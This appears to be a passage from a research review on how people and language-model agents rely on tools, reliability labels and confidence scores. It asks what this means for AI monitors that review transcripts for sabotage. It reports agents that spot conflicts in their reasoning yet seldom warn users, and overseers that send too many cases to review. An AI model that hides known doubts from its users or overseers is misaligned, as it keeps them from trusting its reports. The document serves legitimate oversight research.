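In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

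Matching sounds sensible but is worse than a fixed rule when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who responds to a random 75 will respond to about 56 true alarms and correctly ignore about 6 false ones, which makes 62.5% of their choices correct. Someone who responds to every alarm will be correct 75% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of alarms is true, the two strategies are correct with probability

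$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

The first is never larger than the second, and they are equal only when *p* is 0, ½ or 1.

Probability matching is still a poor strategy when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the earlier example, 585 of 10,000 transcripts were flagged, and 15.4% of those contained sabotage. A monitor that matched probabilities would send 15.4% of the flagged transcripts (90), chosen at random, to review.

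| Policy | Missed case costs 5 | Missed case costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 500 | 5,000 |
| Review every flagged transcript | 635 | 1,085 |
| Review a random 15.4% of flagged transcripts | 521 | 4,398 |

The expected loss from matching is a weighted average of the expected losses from the two fixed rules, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. When a missed case causes a large loss, matching has about four times the expected loss of reviewing every flag.

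*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people keep matching even when real money is at stake and there is no discoverable pattern that might make matching reasonable. Many of them rate the fixed rule as better once someone describes it. They already knew the probabilities but hadn't thought of the rule.

### Doctors who combined the evidence badly

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) sometimes showed professional radiologists an AI's predicted probabilities when they assessed a case, and sometimes showed them information about the patient that the AI didn't have. The patient information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not.

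The researchers trace this to two errors. The doctors gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves, although both came partly from the same image.

An invented case shows how the errors interact. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and the doctor's reading of the X-ray multiplies the odds by 6. The AI's prediction on its own would also multiply the odds by 6, but the doctor has already noticed most of what the AI detected, so it justifies only a further factor of 2. The correct probability is therefore 57%. A doctor who treats the AI as independent will multiply by 6 again and reach 80%. If the same doctor also underweights the AI and multiplies by only 3, the answer is 67%, which is closer because the two errors happen to partly offset each other. When the AI disagrees with the doctor, underweighting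 keeps the doctor too close to the original view.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is best to give each case either to a doctor or to the AI, and rarely to a doctor with AI assistance. This favours using the reliability information in code that routes cases, rather than showing it to the person who decides.

### Rankings, and the case for delay

Police laboratories use software that compares a crime-scene fingerprint with a large database and returns a list of candidates, the most similar first. A candidate's rank works as a crude confidence score. In a study published in 2012, researchers slipped 3,680 of these lists, containing 55,200 comparisons, into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. They moved the matching print up or down the list and found that its position affected the examiners' decisions.

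It can be reasonable for an examiner to give some weight to the computer's ranking, because the top candidate usually is the likeliest match. But a court may then count the computer's match and the expert's confirmation as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the ranking influenced the expert. Outside information also tends to influence examiners most when the prints are hard to judge, which is when an independent opinion would be most valuable.

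Forensic scientists have proposed that examiners study the crime-scene print alone and record its features before they see the candidates, preferably without their ranks or scores. A developer could impose the same delay on an AI overseer. The fingerprint experiment demonstrates the bias, but it doesn't show that changing the order corrects it.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to provide instructions that state each system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

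These rules cover roughly what Yin and colleagues and Cabrera and colleagues tested: overall error rates and descriptions of weak spots. They don't require a confidence score for each output. Because they protect oversight by people, they set no equivalent standard for what a developer must tell an AI monitor. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

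### Which causes could carry over to language models

Automated overseers can't get tired in the way people do. A monitor that starts afresh with each transcript reads the ten-thousandth as attentively as the first, and hasn't learned from earlier false alarms to ignore new ones. But an auditing agent's record of its investigation grows as it works, so it could handle late evidence worse than early evidence, or start to dismiss a tool after several false alarms.

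One drawback of starting afresh is that a monitor with no memory can't learn to discount a false label the way the workers in Yin and colleagues' experiments did, so the label could keep misleading it indefinitely.

People skip checks because checking is tiring or they are busy, and Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the things that affect how well people monitor automation. A language model doesn't get tired, but training that rewards short answers or low computing costs could also lead it to skip checks.

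Misreading probabilities is the human error most likely to carry over to language models, because their training text includes examples of people ignoring base rates and counting the same evidence twice. Unlike a radiologist in a busy clinic, though, a model that can run code can apply Bayes' rule exactly each time, provided it identifies the problem as one that calls for the rule and has accurate information about how much its sources overlap.

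Probability matching could also arise without any misunderstanding. A language model produces a probability for each possible next word, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a monitor gives "review" a 15% probability on a certain kind of transcript, it will send about 15% of such transcripts to review, much as Bliss and colleagues' students would have done. Developers can prevent this by always taking the most likely answer or, better, by reading the probability directly and applying a threshold based on how harmful a missed case would be.

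In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, confidence scores couldn't improve the final guesses because people's own guesses were no better than the model's when it was unsure, not because of a psychological obstacle. Confidence scores would also fail to help an overseer that fails on the same cases as its tools, and the studies of AI judges found that language models often make the same mistakes.

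## Do language models trust their tools too much, and does a reliability label correct it?

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models. They give an agent a tool, make the tool return something false, and count how often the false result reaches the agent's answer. Some then add a label stating how far to trust the tool. The agents answered questions, summarised documents, did arithmetic or played simulated games of cooperation. They weren't judging other AI systems, so the results apply to overseers only by analogy.

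### What agents do with wrong results

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 14 models and three tools. The first tool was a web search, which the agents used to answer 418 factual questions. Before an agent saw the search results, another model rewrote them to support a false answer the researchers had chosen. For a question about who is chancellor of Germany, the false answer was either Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, "11", or Teslan Fengrave, an invented person. The rewriting applied to every search, so an agent that searched again normally found the same false answer.

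The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that summarises a document without passing on the text. The researchers changed one main claim in each summary. In the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they replaced "attention" with "convolution" as the mechanism the Transformer relies on. The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

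The table gives averages for these plausible errors. The override rate, as before, counts only items that the model gets right without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Range across models | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

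The override rate is the better evidence of overreliance. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, solved about 94% of the arithmetic problems without the executor. When it had the executor, it gave the executor's wrong number on 60% of the problems it could solve alone.

Agents were more likely to reject errors that were far from the truth. They adopted 12.6% of unrelated search answers, such as "11", and 36.9% of invented ones. They repeated 56% of wrong numbers that had the right sign, but only 15% of those with the sign reversed. This isn't very reassuring for oversight, where many errors will be plausible.

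Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the planted answer 49% to 59% of the time, and their override rates were 33% to 40%.

The highest rates came from a test in which seven models answered 60 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The models could not read the texts but could ask a sub-agent for a report. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence in the report, the models gave the false answer 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, though some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. With unaltered reports the models were 99.2% accurate, so following the report was a good policy as long as nobody had tampered with it. A monitor that reads only another model's summary of a transcript is in a similar position.

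### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents had noticed something wrong. Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-235B, an open model whose full reasoning the researchers could read. In its "thinking" mode, it adopted a plausible but wrong number from the executor in 173 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of them and contained the correct number in nearly two-thirds, but the model warned the user in only 12.

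Across all the models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that repeated a false result came with a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, wrote about two-thirds of those warnings.

These figures cover only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so they don't show how often a doubt led to a correction. The count of conflicts also includes remarks about rounding or formatting. The arithmetic prompt included an instruction to use the tool, so some agents may have treated the tool's output as the answer the task required, even if they had worked out a different one.

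Still, many agents had the information they needed. The researchers trained probes on three models' activations just after the first result from the code executor, using only runs in which the agent went on to accept the number. The probes distinguished correct numbers from corrupted ones with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000, though some of the corrupted numbers contained very large errors, which probably made the task easier. If a model already represents the difference but doesn't act on it, adding a reliability label can't fully fix the problem.

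### Following one tool almost every time

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to sort research papers into 40 subjects. The agents could call a graph neural network, which used the citations between papers to predict a subject and gave a confidence figure. Another call returned an anomaly score, and the instructions explained that a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong. Each agent could make up to six calls per paper.

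An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the group of papers. The network was right on only 30% of papers in the hardest group and 71% in the easiest. In 83% of queries, the agent made exactly one tool call, which retrieved the predicted subject but not the anomaly score.

The agent had no better option for most papers than to follow the network, even though this looks like blind trust. Without tools, it was right on between 16% and 42% of papers. Two other small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network on only 53% and 60% of papers. As a result, their accuracy was 32% and 36%, compared with the network's 49%.

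Wang and Vemuri measure how much accuracy agents lose by deferring, compared with a selector that picks, for each paper, an agent that got it right if any did. In the easiest group, an agent that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers was right 81% of the time, ten percentage points more than the network, but the agents that followed the network didn't have that lookup. When the researchers used the network's confidence and three other features to predict which source to use, they recovered only about a sixth to a third of the possible improvement. They left the anomaly score out of this analysis, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking it would have helped.

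The paper also reports that agreement rises with capability, from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. All of these models are small and from one family. The override rates of 33% to 40% in Yang and colleagues' test suggest that much larger models don't defer as completely.

The study does show that an agent may not read a warning signal in a separate call. A developer who wants an overseer to know how reliable a tool is should include that information with the tool's output. Even that may not be enough, because the network's answer came with a confidence figure and the agent followed the answer anyway.

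### When a wrong tool is worse than no tool

Comparing an agent's performance with correct and false tool results shows how much it loses when a tool fails, but not whether it should have used the tool at all. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) added a third condition in which the tool returned no evidence, while the prompt and available actions stayed the same. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer for questions and the percentage correct for the other tasks.

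| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The agents always did much worse with a misleading tool than with one that returned nothing. Of these tasks, fact-checking is the closest to a judge's work, since the agent has to decide whether evidence supports a claim. These are older models, and the tool's results were misleading on every call. When only the first search was misleading and later ones returned correct evidence, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1. So a tool that fails repeatedly within a case is far more dangerous than one that fails occasionally, even if both have the same error rate across many cases.

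Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents about the simplest reliability information possible, a warning that tool results might be unreliable. When 30% to 70% of the results were corrupted, the warning added 1.4 to 5.7 points. Agents that used more hedging words after their first search were also more likely to fail, so hedging was a poor sign of actual caution.

A filter in the search tool did little better. It ran each query twice and discarded the result if the two versions differed too much. In the Qwen2.5-7B tests it never let a corrupted result through, yet it raised the score by at most 5.9 points, and for Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the score. The filter helped so little because an agent without evidence has to rely on its own knowledge. At the highest corruption rate, it raised the success rate by 50 points on questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without evidence and lowered it by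 5.4 points on the others, though chance could explain that loss.

Similarly, a reliability label that marks a result as probably wrong does little for an agent unless the agent has another source or a good answer of its own.

### Whether a tool result has special authority

Models might trust a claim more because it arrives as a tool result. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5. The model had to give a named item's colour code or abstain, and its only evidence was an often incorrect record in the conversation.

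In the first experiment, Opus 5 gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it. When the same kind of claim appeared in an earlier remark by the assistant, it did so in none of 22 usable trials. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 and none of 24. These differences could reflect the remark's lack of support rather than special trust in tools. So in the last experiment, Bronder told the model in advance to expect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and to inspect both. Opus 5 gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the ordinary text.

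A model can clearly adopt a false claim without a tool result, since presenting the text as material for the task is enough. The experiment doesn't prove that the two formats have equal weight, because both rates are close to the maximum. Opus 5 had no other evidence about the codes, so its answers weren't necessarily mistakes.

Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted false search results at about the same rate whether the results came from a tool (75.4%) or from the user (77.4%). But the models adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results from the code executor and only 1.8% of those the user stated. The tool version of the prompt also instructed the models to use the executor, and following that instruction could explain much of the gap. Overseers' prompts usually introduce tools as evidence to use, which makes high adoption more likely.

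### "Low", "High", 0.10 and 0.95

Yang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of reliability labels, using six of their models and the plausible false search results. They labeled each result with either a source name or a reliability rating, given as a word or a number. In one version they also instructed the models to consider the source or stated reliability when choosing an answer, and in a second they left that instruction out. The figures are average adoption rates, so lower is better.

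| Label on the false results | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 75.4% |
| Low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| High | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| Reuters | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| X | 71.1% | 74.9% |

Comparing the "Low" label with no label doesn't isolate the label's effect, because only the agents with the label had also been told to consider reliability. That instruction might make an agent more careful whatever the label. This seems to have happened with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It adopted 81.4% of the false results without a label, and between 66.8% and 74.6% in every labelled condition with the instruction, including when the false results were labelled "High".

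Comparing "Low" with "High" avoids this problem, because both groups had the instruction and a label, and only the word on the label differed. The comparison partly serves as a random-score control. All six models adopted fewer false results under "Low". On questions where agents saw the planted answer in both conditions, the average difference was 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 5.9. The difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for their 154 comparisons.

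The agents used the label, but only slightly. If 100 questions had false search results, changing the label from "High" to "Low" would prevent four or five wrong answers and leave about 70. Changing a numerical label from 0.95 to 0.10 had an even smaller effect, reducing adoption by 2.3 points, which was not significant after the correction. Without the instruction, no label had a significant effect on average. If a developer adds a reliability field to a tool's output but doesn't mention it in the prompt, it will probably have very little effect.

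The six models answered about 53% of the questions correctly without searching. An agent that knew this, and took 0.10 to be the chance that a search result was correct, would keep its own answer to most questions it had an answer for, so adoption of 71.5% is too high for such an agent. Some adoption is reasonable, because an agent with no idea of the answer loses little by repeating a doubtful one. Yang and colleagues report adoption rates for the labels but not override rates, so it is unclear how much of the remaining adoption was overreliance.

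Some features of the design may have weakened the labels' effect. Every result in a search had the same label, so agents couldn't use it to choose a better result. Each result also had a relevance score from the search engine, and an agent may have given that score more weight than the label. The source labels could contradict the web addresses, which kept their original domains, so a result marked "Reuters" might have come from another site. The effect could be larger with labels that differ between results and match the rest of the page.

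### Labels on correct results

A reliability label is useful if it makes an agent reject more wrong results without rejecting many correct ones. Yang and colleagues put labels only on false results, so their experiment measures whether labels make agents reject wrong results, but not whether a "Low" label would also make them reject correct ones.

This would hardly matter if labels were perfect, since every correct result would be marked "High". But an error rate describes a whole tool. If a detector is right 60% of the time and the overseer's prompt calls its reliability low, that label also covers the detector's correct outputs. An overseer that became equally suspicious of all the detector's outputs would avoid some errors but also reject some true detections, and the net effect could be good or bad.

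Bronder's first experiment included a small test of labelled correct records. One group of tool results carried extra fields, including a status of "unchecked" and a notice that retrieval is not verification. When the record was false, Opus 5 gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials with these fields and 14 of 24 without them. When the record was correct, it gave the right code in 3 of 12 trials with the fields and 11 of 12 without them. The label appears to have made the model ignore most of the correct records without reducing its reliance on false ones.

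That reading is too strong, because the correct code never appeared anywhere else in the conversation and Opus 5 could not know which records were true. Any difference in how it treated true and false records must come from chance or from preferences among the three colour codes, so it makes more sense to combine them. The model used 25 of 36 records without the extra fields and 18 of 36 with them, and abstained on the rest. The drop is consistent with general caution, but it could also be chance. The fields also changed the layout of the record, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the drop.

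In a separate run, Opus 5 had a tool that could look up the correct code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. When a model can freely use an independent check that always works, it may not need to know how reliable the original record is.

### Asking the agent to compare or verify

A developer can also tell an agent how to handle doubtful results without rating any of them. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on the same six models. "Compare" told the agent to compare a tool's result with its own knowledge before answering. "Verify" told it to run one different check if the two conflicted. "Disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user. The first figure in each cell is the agent's accuracy when the tool was correct, and the second is how often the agent adopted the tool's result when it was wrong.

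| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

"Compare" reduced adoption most for search and sub-agents but lowered accuracy by 3.3 and 4.4 points when the tool was right. "Verify" caused no such loss, so Yang and colleagues recommend starting with it.

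For search, though, nearly all of the accuracy lost under "Compare" came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% when the results were correct. The other five models averaged about 95% with or without the instruction. In the runs with false results, Qwen3-30B received the planted answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 380 normally, so it may have stopped searching and answered from memory. The accuracy lost on sub-agent reports was spread over more models. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest fall, from 75.7% to 64.2%.

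When the researchers compared the same questions, "Verify", a general instruction to check, and the "Low" label each reduced adoption of false search results by 4.0 points. The label was always accurate because every result that carried it was false, but someone would have to know this to write it. The instruction can be given without that knowledge.

Verification also had little chance to succeed in this experiment. A second search normally returned the same planted answer, and the code executor changed every number by the same factor. An agent could have detected the executor's error by asking it to compute 1 + 1, but no further search would have revealed that the planted answer was false. The instruction might have worked much better with an independent source, as in Bronder's run with a reliable lookup.

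Training the models was no more effective. The best method reduced adoption by at most 4.8 points, and some methods increased it. Steering changes a model's activations directly while it runs. A strong setting cut Qwen3-30B's adoption of wrong arithmetic from 58% to 3%, but it also cut the model's accuracy with a correct executor from 100% to 10%.

### Stated accuracy

An agent might respond weakly to the labels "Low" and "High" because they are vague. The experiments in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) used exact accuracy figures instead. Two models, Gemma and Qwen, answered multiple-choice questions after reading a predictor's answers. The experiments varied the predictor's stated accuracy but kept its answers the same.

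For a question with four options, Bayes' rule gives the correct response. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *r* and spreads its errors evenly over the other options. If it predicts D, the likelihood ratio for D against any other option is

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At 25% accuracy the ratio is 1, so the prediction carries no information. Below 25%, a prediction of D is evidence against D. It should cut the odds of D to about 1/6 of their prior value if the predictor is right 5% of the time, and to about 1/33 if it is right 1% of the time. If the predictor is never right, the prediction should rule D out.

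Both models moved substantially towards the predicted answer when the predictor's stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. They also moved further at 1% than at 5%, though they should have moved less. In this range, the models responded to the suggestion but largely failed to use the stated accuracy. Workers in Cabrera and colleagues' study had a similar difficulty when an AI was right about only 20% of certain hotel reviews, but they had to infer that the reverse answer was better, whereas it takes hardly any inference to see that a predictor with 0% accuracy is wrong.

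To use a reliability label well, a model also needs an estimate of its own accuracy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine models in which the more likely a model was to answer correctly alone, the more reliable a source had to be before it helped. On questions that models almost always got wrong, most models became more accurate even with a source that was always wrong but close. No rule based only on the source's reliability was optimal for any of the nine models. So "trust this tool if it is at least 80% accurate" may be good advice for a weak overseer but not for a strong one.

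### Exact probabilities

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, separated working out how reliable a partner is from deciding what to do about it, two steps that the label experiments combine. They put seven models through 324 simulated scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or replace it. Some scenarios involve alarms or allocating reviews, but the models were managing ordinary tasks, not judging another AI's conduct. The rules include every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice for each decision.

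In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. For each type there is a 70% chance that the partner is good, meaning that it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. If the first X job succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the partner is good at X to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of replacing the partner's X ability with a fresh draw, good or bad with equal probability. The chance that it is good at X is now

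$$0.6 \times 0.875 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.725,$$

and the chance that it succeeds at the last job is

$$0.9 \times 0.725 + 0.3 \times 0.275 = 0.735.$$

A failure would cost 12 units and has a probability of 0.265, so delegating the job has an expected cost of 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.5, so the model should delegate. If the first job had failed, the expected cost of delegating would be 5.88 and the backup would be better. The Y job doesn't affect the decision in either case.

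GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three points in 314 of the 324 scenarios (96.9%), while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. These other models usually erred by buying too much protection, not by ignoring evidence. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a partner's basic contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they overpaid in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure.

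The models also bought tests that weren't worth the fee. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was to skip testing, Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29, Gemini in 26 and Sol in none. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests had no expected benefit even before subtracting the fee. An overseer with this habit might respond to a poor error rate by sending far too many cases to human reviewers, which would look careful.

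In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang then gave the model the result of the first step before each decision: the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, given everything observed so far. The model still had to work out the expected costs. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right, a net gain of one across 59 comparable decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, a net gain of one across 46. Sol, which had made no errors before, made one.

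Across all seven models, exact probabilities improved 18 decisions and worsened 10, out of 396 where the answers with and without them were both valid. Chance could easily produce that split. The apparent exception is Qwen3.8 27B, whose number of perfect scenarios rose from 12 to 20. Six of its eight improved decisions replaced invalid responses, so the main benefit may have been that the model finished its answers.

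Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once with the probabilities and once without. A language model may choose differently when it is run again, so some of the corrections and some of the spoiled decisions could be ordinary variation. The results therefore don't establish that the extra figures confused the models. Repeating the run without the probabilities would show how much the decisions vary on their own.

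The comparison with Sol is more informative. Sol plays almost perfectly from the stated rules, so it can already work out the probabilities and act on them, and it gains nothing from being given them. The weaker models had more to gain, but many of their mistakes came after the point where they would have worked out the probabilities. To help them, a developer would probably have to supply the expected cost of each option or make the decision in code.

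### Monitors and judges

A search found no experiment in which a monitor or judge was told a tool's error rate. The closest match is *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell if a document is still current. One arm gives a language model a status line from a registry, and another uses the registry lookup alone. The researchers also damage the registry by removing up to half of its entries or making 10% of them spurious. Comparing the two arms can show whether the judge adds anything to the registry lookup, including when the registry is faulty.

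Without such results for monitors, the best guide may be how agents handle material they can't already know. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false claims in 24% of summaries of well-known older papers, but in 55% of summaries of papers published after the models' training data ended. The transcripts an overseer reads are also new to it, so it has no prior knowledge to check a false summary against. Unlike the agents in the sub-agent test, however, it often has the original transcript. A reliability label could therefore be more useful to an overseer than to those agents, provided that the overseer reads the transcript when the label gives it reason to.

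## Does a confidence score on each output help?

Unlike the uniform labels in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a confidence score on each output can help an agent tell good results from bad ones if correct outputs tend to score higher. Most research on these scores covers ordinary question answering and tool use, and only a few studies have tested judges.

### Asking the model for a number

The easiest way to get a score is to have the model state the probability that its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, and graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score. This is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and improving either calibration or discrimination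 lowers it.

A model that guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is what a model would score if it claimed certainty every time and was wrong on 37% of the questions.

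A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with how it acts. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, had 20 models answer questions and then decide whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite its good Brier score in the other study, kept 97% of its answers and withdrew right ones about as often as wrong ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Keeping almost every answer isn't clearly a fault in a model that is usually right, because the best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. Still, a developer can't assume that a model with good stated probabilities will act on them.

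On 139 solutions to difficult programming problems, *Proxy Confidence* reports that an agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598, not far above chance.

### Token probabilities

A developer who can see a model's next-token probabilities can use them in two ways. One is to calculate the probability the model gave its own wording, which is a poor guide to truth because a common phrase can be likely and false. The other is to ask a model whether an answer is correct and record the probability it gives to "yes".

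Recording the probability a model assigns to its verdict works better than asking it for a confidence score. *Proxy Confidence* compared the two using Qwen3-32B, an open model, to check other agents' actions. Switching from a stated score between 0 and 100 to the probability of the verdict raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. The model was the same in both cases, so the stated score must have lost information that the model had.

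The main obstacle is that companies that sell access to leading models usually hide these probabilities. Training on human feedback can also distort them, according to earlier work that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Running a model several times and counting how often it gives the same answer produces a confidence score without access to the model's probabilities. The score is useful only if the answers vary more when the model is wrong. *Proxy Confidence* tested this with five runs per task. Two agents from one leading family made the identical tool call 94% to 96% of the time, and agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. For two agents from another family, whose calls varied more, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81.

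AI judges can also repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons for it. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had AI judges check whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. The judges gave the same yes-or-no verdict in more than 99% of repeated runs. But when an instruction required counting words, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of runs, mainly because the judges reported different counts. The verdicts could still be right, since a judge that counts 150 words in one run and 160 in the next is correct both times that the text is under 200. But an overseer who saw only a perfect agreement score couldn't tell that the judge counts unreliably.

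### A second model

The remaining method has another model score the output. In *Proxy Confidence*, this second model reads the conversation, the tool descriptions and the agent's proposed call, and its token probabilities provide several scores. The verdict is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct. The likelihood score is how probable the exact values in the call, such as a date or a file name, are under that model. A variant subtracts how probable those values would be without the user's request, so that a value doesn't score well merely for being common. The table compares the AUROC of the two basic scores with that of the agent's stated confidence.

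| Setting | Verdict | Likelihood | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding tasks | 0.894 | not applicable | 0.788 |
| Short function calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.636 |
| Calls that use the results of other calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Calls missing a value that the tool requires | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |

The verdict is good at spotting calls that look wrong as a whole but performs close to chance when a required value is missing. The likelihood score is better at finding wrong values. A developer who doesn't know which mistakes to expect can combine the two by averaging their rankings. Across six settings, the combined score's AUROC was never more than 0.019 below that of the best available score, while the verdict's was as much as 0.18 below. Scoring takes only about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call.

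A second model can only catch an error it can recognise from what it reads. If the evidence of the error is a fact outside the conversation, such as whether a web page is accurate, the scores above can't reflect it.

### What recalibration can repair

Judges are generally overconfident. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) says they systematically state more confidence than their accuracy supports. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models on a benchmark for judges and shows that some have calibration gaps at both low and high confidence. The usual remedy is recalibration, which uses labelled examples to replace each score with the share of outputs at that score that were correct.

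Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, set out what this can achieve. If *P* is the original score, *τ*(*P*) the replacement and *q*(*P*) the true share of correct answers among those scored *P*, the Brier score is

$$N + I + E\big[(\tau(P) - q(P))^2\big].$$

*N* is uncertainty that nobody could remove with the information available about the answers. *I* comes from predictable differences between answers with the same score. Recalibration can reduce only the last term.

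In their example, a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Each of its mistakes comes from confusing minutes with hours. The Brier score is

$$0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.9^2 = 0.17.$$

Recalibrating every score to 0.8 makes the calibration perfect and lowers this to 0.16, all of which is *I*. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every mistake, but the score would be 0.8 on all of them. An overseer could do better than the score by reading the answers, provided it didn't simply accept 0.8 for each one.

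A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Suppose accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and reviewing an answer counts as a loss of 0.1, so the right policy is to accept answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. For Qwen's answers to a set of maths problems, recalibration lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below that threshold, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

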